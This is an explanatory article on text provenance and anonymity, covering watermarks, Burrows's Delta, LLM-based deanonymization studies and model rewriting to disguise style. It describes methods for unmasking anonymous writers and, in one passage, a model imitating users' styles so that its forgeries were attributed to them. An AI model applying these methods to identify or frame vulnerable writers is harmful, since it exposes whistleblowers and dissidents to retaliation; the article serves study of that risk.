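# Text provenance and the anonymity of vulnerable writers

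## What is the conflict between text provenance and anonymous writing?

Text provenance is who or what produced a piece of writing, with what tools, and when. A provenance scheme is any method for establishing this. Language models now write prose that readers often cannot tell from a person's, so most current work on provenance deals with the narrower question of whether a model wrote a given text. People have written anonymously for centuries, publishing without their names or under invented ones, often to avoid punishment.

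Writing style can identify an author, so someone who has to stay anonymous can ask a language model to reword a text before publishing it, in the hope of disguising their style. The result is partly machine-written, so a provenance scheme that works will flag it. Some schemes can also identify the account that asked for the rewording.

People want provenance for ordinary and mostly good reasons. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution (Srinivasan, 2024), lists several: combating spam, scams, targeted harassment and disinformation; keeping exams and hiring honest; authenticating evidence in court; and helping AI developers avoid training new models on the output of old ones. Hardly any of these uses requires a writer's name. The conflict with anonymity starts when someone wants the name anyway, as an investigator pursuing a scammer would.

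### What a provenance scheme can find out

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The minister resigned on", it might give "Monday" 30%, "Friday" 25%, "principle" 4%, and tiny shares to thousands of others. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Srinivasan compares the random draw to rolling virtual dice.

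When a language model rewords a text, its random choices of words replace many of the small choices the writer would have made. A provider can also use a secret key to bias those random choices, so that the output contains a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't see but the holder of the key can test for. Watermarking works only where the model has some choice of wording. In Srinivasan's examples, a children's story is easy to watermark, computer code is harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence is impossible because only one sequence of words is correct.

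Srinivasan describes four approaches: watermarks, detectors that examine only the wording, signed records that travel with a file, and databases in which a provider stores the text its models have generated. They differ a good deal in how close they can come to identifying a person.

| Scheme | What the checker examines | What the checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | The wording alone | Whether a model probably wrote the text |
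| Watermark with one key for all users | The wording and the provider's secret key | Whether that provider's model was involved |
| Watermark with a key or message for each account | The wording and the provider's secret keys | Which account produced the text |
| Signed metadata | A cryptographically signed record attached to the file | Which tool made the file, and sometimes who signed it |
| Provider's records | Stored outputs and account logs | Which account asked for the text, and when |

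An account can often be traced to a person through a payment card, a phone number or an email address. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) point out that a watermark is simply hidden data, and they expected most makers of watermarks to want it to carry a unique identifier, the time of creation and the authorship. Because writers can't see the watermark, they may not be able to tell whether it records only that a model was involved or identifies the account that used it.

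### Who needs to write without a name

Here, a vulnerable writer is someone who risks punishment, violence or serious loss if identified as the author of a text. Dissidents and whistleblowers are familiar examples. Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, adds journalists and their sources, lawyers, members of ethnic and religious minorities, and people persecuted for their sexuality. Survivors of domestic abuse are also vulnerable. Cooper et al. (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a guide for engineers who design internet standards, note that monitoring an abuse shelter's internet traffic can put people in physical danger. Exiles who write in a second language may use a language model only to correct their grammar and still produce text that a detector or watermark test flags.

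Some of these people need anonymity and others need pseudonymity. Post and Nunziato's *Anonymous Political Speech* distinguishes anonymous texts, which have no author's name, from pseudonymous ones, which have a false or fictitious name. A single leak can be unsigned, but a dissident who comments on events every week usually wants a pen name so that readers can follow the work and learn whether to trust it. However, the pen name also links each new text to all the earlier ones. Cooper et al. describe the same problem with technical identifiers: if a person keeps using one device ID or email address, observers can connect all of that person's messages over time. A watermark tied to an account would likewise connect texts that their author had published under different names.

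The more people who could have written an unsigned text, the better hidden its author is. Pfitzmann and Hansen, in *Anon Terminology*, define anonymity as being "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". For a text, this set is everyone who could have written it, given the available evidence. Its size depends on what the searcher knows, so a newspaper reader may face millions of possible authors while the author's employer faces a dozen. Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that the searcher forgets nothing, so the set normally only shrinks.

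Suppose a ministry official wants to publish an account of wrongdoing that contains facts known to only 50 people, including her. Her anonymity set is those 50 people before anyone examines her prose. If the ministry has no other evidence, each of them has a 2% chance of being the author.

Size alone does not protect her. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that a set of a given size protects its members best when all of them are equally likely to be the source. Suppose the ministry compares the account with old memos and finds a resemblance that is 100 times more likely if she wrote the account than if a colleague did. The odds that she wrote it rise from 1:49 to 100:49, a probability of about 67%. If 10,000 people had known the facts, the same resemblance would have put the probability at about 1%. Writers with the most damaging things to say tend to come from small circles, so fairly weak evidence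 can expose them. It can also expose the wrong person, which Cooper et al. call misattribution, and any of the other 49 might suffer for a text that she wrote.

In their classical theory of anonymity, Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of their paper that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption suits the study of computer networks, where encryption can hide the content in transit. But as they say, nothing can hide a message from its recipient, and everyone is a recipient of a public text, including a ministry trying to identify the writer. Tools that conceal her internet address don't change what her sentences can reveal about her.

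A language model appeals to her because it might blur her style. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, while a local model runs on her own machine from published weights. Either might work, but the hosted one may also add a watermark, and the provider may keep a copy of her draft with her account details. Even a finding that the text came from one provider's model could hurt her. If the ministry finds in its network logs that only eight of the 50 ever used that service, and assumes that the author did so at work, it can narrow its search to those eight without reading an account number.

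The conflict is narrower than it first appears, because a scheme could in principle reveal that a model helped write a text without revealing who used it. But the same infrastructure can usually be extended to identify the user's account, and in a small group, even knowing that a model was used narrows down who the writer could be. Any protection that hides an official from her ministry will also hide a propagandist posing as 50 invented citizens.

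### The legal case for anonymous speech

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of this trade-off long before language models, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and put her name on some, but signed others only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required a name and address on anything designed to influence voters, and the state elections commission fined her $100 after a school official complained. Nobody suggested that the leaflets contained anything false. McIntyre died during the case, and her executor took it to the Supreme Court, which ruled against Ohio 7–2.

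Ohio had offered two justifications for its ban on unsigned leaflets. One was that voters need to know who is addressing them. The Court replied that an author may include or leave out a name like any other part of a document's content, and that the name of an unknown private citizen tells a reader very little. The Court took the other justification, preventing fraud and libel, more seriously. But Ohio already had laws against false statements in campaigns, and the ban also applied to true ones. It was also unclear how much the ban would help against a determined liar, who could print a false name. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It conceded that people abuse anonymity, and left open whether a state could justify a more limited identification requirement.

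Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissented in *McIntyre* (1995). According to MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, his main argument was that people who must sign their names are less likely to lie, and that readers can better judge a text when they know who wrote it. The legal publisher Justia adds on its page for the case that he would have allowed exceptions for speakers who faced threats or retaliation. The majority puts the burden on the state to justify unmasking people, while Scalia would put it on the writer in danger, who would have to ask for an exemption. This is difficult to do without first telling some authority who one is.

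Kaye makes the argument under international law. The main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not mention anonymity. Its drafters rejected a proposal to include the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because authors might need the protection and partly because the clause might have prevented the use of pen names. Kaye treats anonymity as enabling free expression, so any restriction on it must pass the same test as a restriction on expression itself. The restriction must be set out in a clear and public law, serve one of a short list of legitimate aims such as national security or the rights of others, and be proportionate and necessary, which means more than useful. In Kaye's view, blanket bans fail this test, and so do rules that make people identify themselves before they can go online. Several states had such rules in 2015. Russia,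 for instance, required bloggers with 3,000 or more daily readers to register with the media regulator.

A special rapporteur's report is not binding, and courts differ on anonymity. Kaye notes that the European Court of Human Rights values anonymity but permits limits on it, and that in *Delfi v. Estonia* it let Estonia hold a news site liable for defamatory comments by anonymous users. Kaye was writing about encryption and tools such as the Tor network, not prose style, though he says the report's analysis should also apply to later technologies.

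If it does, a law that made every provider embed an account number in every text would be hard to defend, since Kaye puts the heaviest burden of justification on measures that affect many people who pose no threat. A mark that shows only that a model was involved would be easier to defend, because it does not require the writer's name. The majority in *McIntyre* quoted a New York judge's remark that readers can see when a text is anonymous and make allowances, but that reassurance applies poorly to model-written text because readers cannot see that a model wrote it. Kaye and *McIntyre* also deal mainly with what governments may require, whereas private companies choose to do much of the marking and logging of text.

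### False positives and base rates

The discussion so far has assumed that a scheme gives the right answer, but tests make mistakes, and the one that matters most to an honest writer is the false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written or unmarked texts that a test wrongly flags. Whether a rate of 1% is small in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that are machine-written.

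Take 10,000 texts, of which a model wrote 100 and people wrote 9,900. A test with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 99 of the human texts. Even if it also catches every one of the 100 machine-written texts, 199 texts now have a flag and almost exactly half of the flags are wrong. If it catches only 80, more than half are wrong. Run the same test on a pile in which a model wrote 5,000 of the 10,000, and it produces about 50 false flags against as many as 5,000 correct ones, so that only about one flag in a hundred is a mistake. The general rule, where *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *s* the share of machine-written texts that the test catches, is:

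share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Srinivasan thought even a 1% rate was unlikely to be good enough for many practical purposes, including spam filtering and education. Gleichauf and Geer point out that people who pass off a model's work as their own do not report it, so nobody knows the true base rate. Without it, an editor who sees a flag cannot tell how likely it is to be correct.

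Even if the official writes every word herself, a test of this kind has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flagging her account, so avoiding language models would not protect her from being accused of using one. A student who is wrongly accused can show drafts and notes and argue the point in person. The official's drafts are in her own style, so showing them to prove that she wrote the text would also help to identify her.

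## Can a writer be identified from text alone?

An investigator can often identify a writer from text alone, but success depends heavily on what they have to compare the text with. They can compare an unsigned text with each suspect's known writing, match the details in it to public profiles, or ask a language model who wrote it. These methods fail on different people, so a writer who is safe from one may have little defence against another.

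### Counting small words

Stylometry identifies or compares authors by measuring their writing habits. It relies mostly on words that readers barely notice, such as "the", "of" and "but", which appear in every text, whatever its subject. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), which applies stylometry to the New Testament, gives the usual reason for counting these words: they carry little or no meaning, and authors use them unconsciously. An official who avoids mentioning her department will probably not think to change how often she writes "but".

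The best-known method is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It starts from a list of the most frequent words in the texts under comparison. Burrows used 150 of them, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012). For each word, the investigator works out how far each writer's rate of use lies from the group's average, counted in standard deviations (a measure of how much members of the group typically differ from that average). The result is the word's z-score. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the unsigned text *Q* and those of a candidate *A*, over all *m* words:

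Δ(*Q*, *A*) = (1/*m*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(*Q*) − *z*ᵢ(*A*)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the probable author.

Suppose the ministry has old memos from all 50 people who could have written the official's account of wrongdoing. The invented figures below compare the account with the memos of two of them. They show how often each of four words appears per 1,000 words, with the z-score in brackets. A real test would compare far more than four.

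| Word | Average of the 50 (standard deviation) | Unsigned account | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (5) | 55 (−1.0) | 57 (−0.6) | 63 (+0.6) |
| of | 32 (4) | 28 (−1.0) | 30 (−0.5) | 30 (−0.5) |
| but | 4 (1) | 6 (+2.0) | 5.5 (+1.5) | 3.5 (−0.5) |
| which | 5 (2) | 8 (+1.5) | 9 (+2.0) | 5 (0.0) |

Official A's z-scores differ from the account's by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a Delta of 0.48. Official B's differ by 1.6, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which gives 1.53, so A is the better match. Using z-scores prevents very common words from dominating the comparison. B's rate for "the" differs from the account's by 8 per 1,000 words and B's rate for "but" by only 2.5, yet the smaller gap counts for more because officials vary so little in their use of "but".

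A low Delta is weaker evidence of authorship than it looks, because the method ranks only the listed candidates and will put one first even if none of the 50 wrote the account. Converting Deltas into probabilities doesn't solve this. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* converts them by giving each candidate a weight of *e*^(−*c*Δ), with *c* fixed at 20 to spread the results out. For the two officials above, that formula makes A more than a billion times as likely as B. With *c* set to 2, the same memos would make A about eight times as likely as B.

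Short texts are harder to attribute. A writer who uses "but" 4 times per 1,000 words should use it about twice in a 500-word statement, and could easily use it once or four times by chance. Those counts are equivalent to 2 and 8 per 1,000, while the officials' usual rates differ by only about 1 per 1,000. Comparing hundreds of different words averages out some of this noise, but a leaflet still gives an investigator much less to measure than a novel does.

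Subject and genre also affect the counts. Memos rarely contain "I", while first-hand accounts use it often. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) therefore removes pronouns from the list, along with words that appear in too few of the texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, break each Delta down into the contributions of individual words to show which words produced a match. This would matter to an accused official, because a match that rests on the name of a project may only show that two people worked on it, while one that rests on "which" suggests a shared habit.

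### From four novelists to 100,000 bloggers

The most famous case of stylometry is the unmasking of J. K. Rowling. In July 2013 *The Sunday Times* received a tip that Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published as the debut of Robert Galbraith. The paper asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, to compare the book with a novel by Rowling and novels by three other British crime writers. Juola looked at word lengths, common words, pairs of words and short runs of letters. The results were mixed, but they pointed to Rowling more consistently than to anyone else, and she admitted it when the paper asked. The tip had come from a partner at her law firm, through a friend of his wife. Stylometry supported a name the paper already had, using two whole novels and a list of four candidates, rather than finding Rowling among all the novelists in Britain.

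*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan et al., 2012) tested whether a classifier could use style to identify the author of an anonymous sample from among 100,000 blogs. The classifier ranked the right author first in over 20% of cases, where a random guess would succeed once in 100,000. When it guessed only when its confidence was high, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors. This already put bloggers' anonymity at risk, though the method required a specialised system and a large body of signed writing to search.

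### Matching people by what they say

Language models have made another kind of search easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used them to match pseudonymous accounts to people, mainly by the details the account holders revealed about their work, interests and lives.

Their pipeline has four stages. First, a model reads a user's posts and summarises the identifying details. Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so that software can shortlist 100 or fewer of many thousands of candidates. A reasoning model compares the shortlist with the target and either picks a match or declines to. Finally, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker chooses the minimum score for accepting one.

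That choice trades precision, the share of guesses that are right, against recall, the share of people with a match whom the system finds. To measure both, the team needed accounts whose owners it already knew. It took 987 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names and links from their forum accounts. The pipeline then tried to find each person's account. At 90% precision, it found 68% of them among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. At 99% precision, it found 45% among the 89,000, while an older method that compared lists of employers, cities, schools and programming languages found 0.1%.

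People who had revealed more were much easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues used only opinions of films to match the posts of 9,781 users of the discussion site Reddit across several communities. At 90% precision, the pipeline matched 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test split users' Reddit histories into earlier and later posts, with a year's gap between them. With 10,000 candidates, the pipeline matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

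*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how much a Reddit user's anonymity set shrank when a model inferred personal details from their posts, by counting the LinkedIn profiles that still fitted the user. The more of a person's activity the model could read, the more details it inferred and the greater the risk of identification.

The attacker may not need a database of candidates. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access a summary of one account at a time. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per account. They also tested it on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly, although the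 team could only check by hand.

Caution is needed because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding, and probably reveal more than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the attack's rate of false matches should hold for more careful users even if its recall does not.

The other reason concerns their estimate that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. To do that, it could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who have no match. The test included 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the matches it made would be right. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is worst for a government that searches a whole population for a few people.

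A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post about the research, *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), reasonably objects that a government would already have paid investigators to hunt for its most wanted critics, so those critics have had to guard their details all along. On this view, the people who lose out are those who were never worth an investigator's time. Lermen and colleagues partly agree, since they say their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mostly reduce the cost. But many people post carelessly for years before they do anything a government would punish, and their old posts are still there when it starts looking.

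### Linking one anonymous text to another

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, start from a text rather than a person and look for other texts by the same writer. An embedding search first narrows tens of thousands of texts to 2,000, which then enter a knockout tournament. Software shuffles them into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two in each group whose sentence length, tone and word choice best match the original text. The winners go into new groups until no more than 20 remain. The tournament runs five times with different groupings, and the texts that keep winning rank highest.

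Researchers tested an authorship search on anonymous peer reviews, in which researchers judge each other's papers, from three years of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote which review, so nine reviewers ran searches on their own reviews and reported the results. In 28% of the searches, the top five results included another review by the same person, and in 44% the top 20 did. Five reviews picked at random would include one about 0.03% of the time.

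Those percentages come from only 25 searches, so 28% means seven of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. The matches may also be partly due to subject matter rather than style, because the embedding model that does the initial filtering compares meaning, and conferences tend to send a reviewer papers on the same few subjects. A match doesn't reveal the reviewer's name, because both reviews are anonymous, but it gives the searcher more text by the same person, and with it more of the details that a search like that of Lermen and colleagues can use.

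### One text and no list

Every method so far compares the text with something. In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested identification without a comparison in *Frontier models need only one text*, a study that also tested models as detectors of AI writing. They gave a language model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, and could use only what it had learned in training. It had to list its evidence, name an author and state how confident it was.

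In such a test, the model may already have been trained on the text with its author's name attached. So the team used texts that had never been public with their authors' names, or that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. By far the largest set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a team member who had been a programme chair of that conference, ran this part of the experiment alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

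The best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The table gives the share of texts for which it and Opus 5.5 named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
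| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| New public reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

The ICML figures allow for small differences in how a name is written. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. Models from other companies did worse. Google's Gemini 4 Argon named 37.7% of the ICML reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested whose weights are public, 5.4%. For now, a searcher who wants the best results has to send the text to a provider. Providers rarely block such requests. Fable 5.2 refused or blocked fewer than 2% of requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface. Of the 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer on 14 through that interface, but on 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

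Longer stories were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence also helps a searcher judge which answers to believe. On the public texts, the model gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

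However, the 87% depends on who was in the test. About 22% of the answers were confident and right, and about 3% were confident and wrong. If a security service ran the same prompt on a forum where the model could name only one writer in 100, and it made confident mistakes about everyone else as often as it did in the test, it would produce nearly six confident wrong names for each confident right one. The real ratio may be better if the model gives fewer confident answers about unfamiliar writers, but we can't tell from the published figures.

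### Who the models recognise

A model's ability to name a writer depends above all on how much of that person's writing was probably in its training data. Desai and colleagues couldn't inspect that data, so they used indirect measures. For Reddit, they counted how often each user had posted in the same community over the previous year. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 2% of comments by users who had not posted there, 13% by those with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% by those with more than 500. For fiction, they used the writer's number of ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 4% of stories by people with no Goodreads profile and of every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings.

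A simpler measure worked better. The team gave the model only a person's name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated unfamiliar.

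The line between known and unknown writers can shift. Models can use more computation to reason before they answer, and this helped most with slightly familiar writers. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, compared with a rise from zero to 8% on unfamiliar accounts. Newer models also do better. Fable 5.2, released less than two months after Opus 5.5, named nearly twice as many Reddit users. Deleting old posts doesn't change models that have already trained on them.

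### Style cues and content cues

A writer's options for staying anonymous depend on whether her style or her subject identifies her. A model can reword her sentences, but if the facts point to her, she has to leave them out, and they may be her reason for writing.

Some of the clues in these experiments come from content. Reviewers often cite their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named the writers of 80% of the public reviews that contained such citations, against 17% of the rest. But subject alone doesn't explain the results. Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers that a detector judged to be human-written, gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked who worked on that problem. Its answers included one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when it had the keywords and 53% when it had the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote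 it, the figure rose to 76%.

The contrast was sharper for journal reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when told only which paper was under review, and 28% of the time when also given the review. This still doesn't isolate style, because a full review contains more opinions and technical judgements as well as more sentences.

The models' explanations combine clues from style and content. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates because of its clipped sentences without subjects and its menacing theme. It identified one journal reviewer from a specialist's reading of a debate in economics, a description of the reviewer's field, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. A model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer. Still, correct answers about ICML reviewers tended to come with explanations that cited technical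 reasoning and references to earlier work, while explanations for wrong answers tended to cite the format of the review. Accuracy also fell, though rarely to zero, when the team had a model disguise the style of the texts, so both style and content seem to matter.

Content is much less useful for identifying a writer when all the candidates know the same things. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. The better model put the true author first 42% of the time, and human researchers did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the humans did worse than chance. Gloire and Mitra describe the result as nearly a fourfold improvement because they compare the model with the humans.

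The model did much worse when the candidates worked on similar problems. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, it narrowed the five names to an average of 1.8 and kept the true author 84% of the time. When Gloire and Mitra used the source that was best at finding people who worked on very similar problems, it kept an average of 2.8 names, and these included the true author 51% of the time. Picking 2.8 of the five names at random would do slightly better, at 56%. The official and her fellow suspects resemble the candidates in the second case, since they all know the same facts.

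### A dissident with little published work

Someone who has published almost nothing is fairly safe from a model that works from memory. Opus 5.5 scored zero out of 91, and Fable 5.2 scored 2% to 4% on inactive Reddit users and authors with no Goodreads profile. This protection weakens once the writer leaves other traces. Lermen and colleagues could identify a person from a LinkedIn profile and enough posts containing personal details, without any work published under the person's real name.

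A pen name makes this harder to manage, because a dissident who comments every week builds up the kind of public record that models train on. The Reddit results are about usernames, which are pen names, so they suggest that a model could recognise an unsigned leak as the work of a well-known pseudonymous commentator. Every detail the commentator has let slip would then apply to the leak too. The results don't show that a model can get from a text to a legal identity. However, an exiled journalist who published under her own name for years before writing anonymously is in a worse position, because a model may connect the new texts directly to her.

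Most of this evidence comes from English-language forums, conferences and magazines. A writer in a language with little text online may be much harder for a model to recognise, but none of these experiments tested that.

### An official whose employer has her emails

The official's risk doesn't depend on whether a model has seen her writing before, because her employer already has samples of it and a list of suspects. A list helps even when the model has to work from memory. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

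The test closest to her situation used emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. *AIDBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for identifying authors with language models, had already listed anonymous platforms for company employees among the systems at risk. Zhang and Zhang ran their tournament on the Enron emails and compared it with the AIDBench method. The tournament's first choice was right 85% of the time with two possible authors and 80% with five. The AIDBench method scored 67% in both cases. Both methods used Qwen1.5-72B, a model from early 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

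However, the test was easier in one respect than identifying the writer of a real leak. It matched emails with other emails, and the model had instructions to look at greetings and sign-offs. An exposé has neither, and people write differently when they are accusing their superiors than when they are arranging a meeting. None of these experiments compared office emails with a leaked account of wrongdoing.

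Even so, the Enron result gives a rough idea of the danger. If five people are equally likely to have written something, the odds on any one of them are 1:4. A method that is right 80% of the time raises the odds on the person it picks to 4:1, a factor of 16. This is well below the factor of 100 in the earlier example of the official and her ministry. For one of 50 equally likely suspects, a factor of 16 would raise the probability of authorship from 2% to about 25%.

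Anyone who knows how the method works could also try to shift suspicion onto a colleague by imitating their writing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only their usernames. The test included 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had already identified from real comments. For 74 of them, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user being imitated. Someone with a colleague's emails would have far more to imitate than a username.

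A court should not convict anyone on a 25% probability that they wrote a text, but a ministry may consider that enough to decide whose phone to search first. It would pick the wrong person three times out of four.

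## Does rewriting by a language model hide the author?

Rewriting a text with a language model usually makes its author harder to recognise but seldom hides the author completely. When Desai and colleagues tested it against two strong models, the share of texts whose author the models could identify fell by about a tenth for some kinds of writing and by nearly two thirds for others. Rewriting helps least when the writer is well known, publishes often under one name, or reports facts that few people know.

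### Disguise by hand

People could disguise their writing style before language models existed. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt asked people with no training in stylometry or linguistics to hide their own style and to imitate another author's, which took them about 30 to 40 minutes. When they hid their style, the attribution methods of that period did no better than random guessing. Imitation succeeded 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the method. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial stylometry*, released two collections of such texts by 57 authors and also studied round-trip translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back.

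Those attribution methods measured style. A current model can also recognise a writer's opinions and expertise, so disguising style by hand may work less well now. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026) argues that manual disguise deserves attention even if machine methods prove more effective. Manual disguise needs no software, and nobody else sees the draft. However, a dissident with a weekly column would have to keep it up for years.

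### How a model rewrites a text

The simplest method is to ask a model to paraphrase the text. The model will change many words, but it has no information about which of the writer's habits are distinctive, so some of them may remain.

Earlier systems tried to control the rewriting more closely. *JAMDEC* (2024) notes that hiding an author differs from ordinary style transfer because there is a style to avoid but no target style. JAMDEC uses small models such as GPT-2, which are too weak to paraphrase well unaided. It picks keywords from the original and forces the model to include them, which keeps the new text on topic. *StyleRemix* (2024) instead adds small sets of extra weights to a model. Each set changes one element of style, so a user can see and choose what changes.

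A newer method, presented in *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to summarise an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples of their work. The same model then rewrites a text to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning. The main version uses Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run locally on an ordinary laptop.

None of these methods comes with a proof that it works. Differential privacy could in theory supply one. It limits how much the output of a randomised process can reveal about the input. Applied to rewriting, it requires that for any two drafts *x* and *x*′, and any output *y*:

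Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*]

Here *M* is the rewriting process and ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more protection. If ε is 0.1, no draft can be more than about 1.1 times as likely as another to produce a given output. This would hide the official's style, but it would also hide her message, because an account of fraud and a recipe for soup would have to produce almost the same range of outputs. A writer who wants to tell readers something specific therefore needs a larger ε, which guarantees very little privacy. At ε = 25, the strictest setting that Khan and colleagues tested, the limit, *e*^ε, is about 72 billion instead of 1.1.

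In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) borrow parts of this approach without claiming the guarantee. Their system rewrites student forum posts, which researchers often can't share for privacy reasons. It reduces each post to a list of points and a template of its structure, then finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five groups, keeping each student's posts together. A model writes one version of the post from each group. The system represents each version's style as a list of numbers, averages the five lists, adds random noise and releases the version closest to the result. This is meant to make the post sound like a type of student rather than a particular one. The rewritten posts were harder to attribute than the originals.

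### What counts as a successful disguise

A good rewrite has to hide the author, keep the meaning and read naturally. Researchers usually measure these separately because a method can easily do well on one by failing another. For example, deleting the whole text would hide the author but lose the meaning.

Khan and colleagues measured attribution with an F1 score, which combines how often a classifier's guesses are right with how many of each author's texts it finds. They measured meaning by the similarity of embeddings, and fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the wording. Lower perplexity generally means smoother prose. The table shows their results on blog posts by ten authors.

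| Version of the text | Attribution F1 (out of 100) | Similarity in meaning (out of 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 41 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.75 | 56 |
| Rewritten to avoid a style profile | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 25 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 100 | 58.1 | 0.81 | 928 |

The stricter privacy setting hid the authors but made the text unreadable, and the looser one neither hid them well nor kept the text very readable. The style profile did better, but random guessing among ten equally prolific authors would score only about 10. The choice of model also mattered a lot. When Khan and colleagues gave the same task to another small model, MiniCPM3-4B, the attribution score fell only to 49.5, a worse result than Llama's plain paraphrase.

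Researchers often combine the measures into one number. Khan and colleagues use relative gain, which is the share of meaning that survives minus the share of attribution that survives:

γ = *S*ₚ/*S*ₒ − *A*ₚ/*A*ₒ

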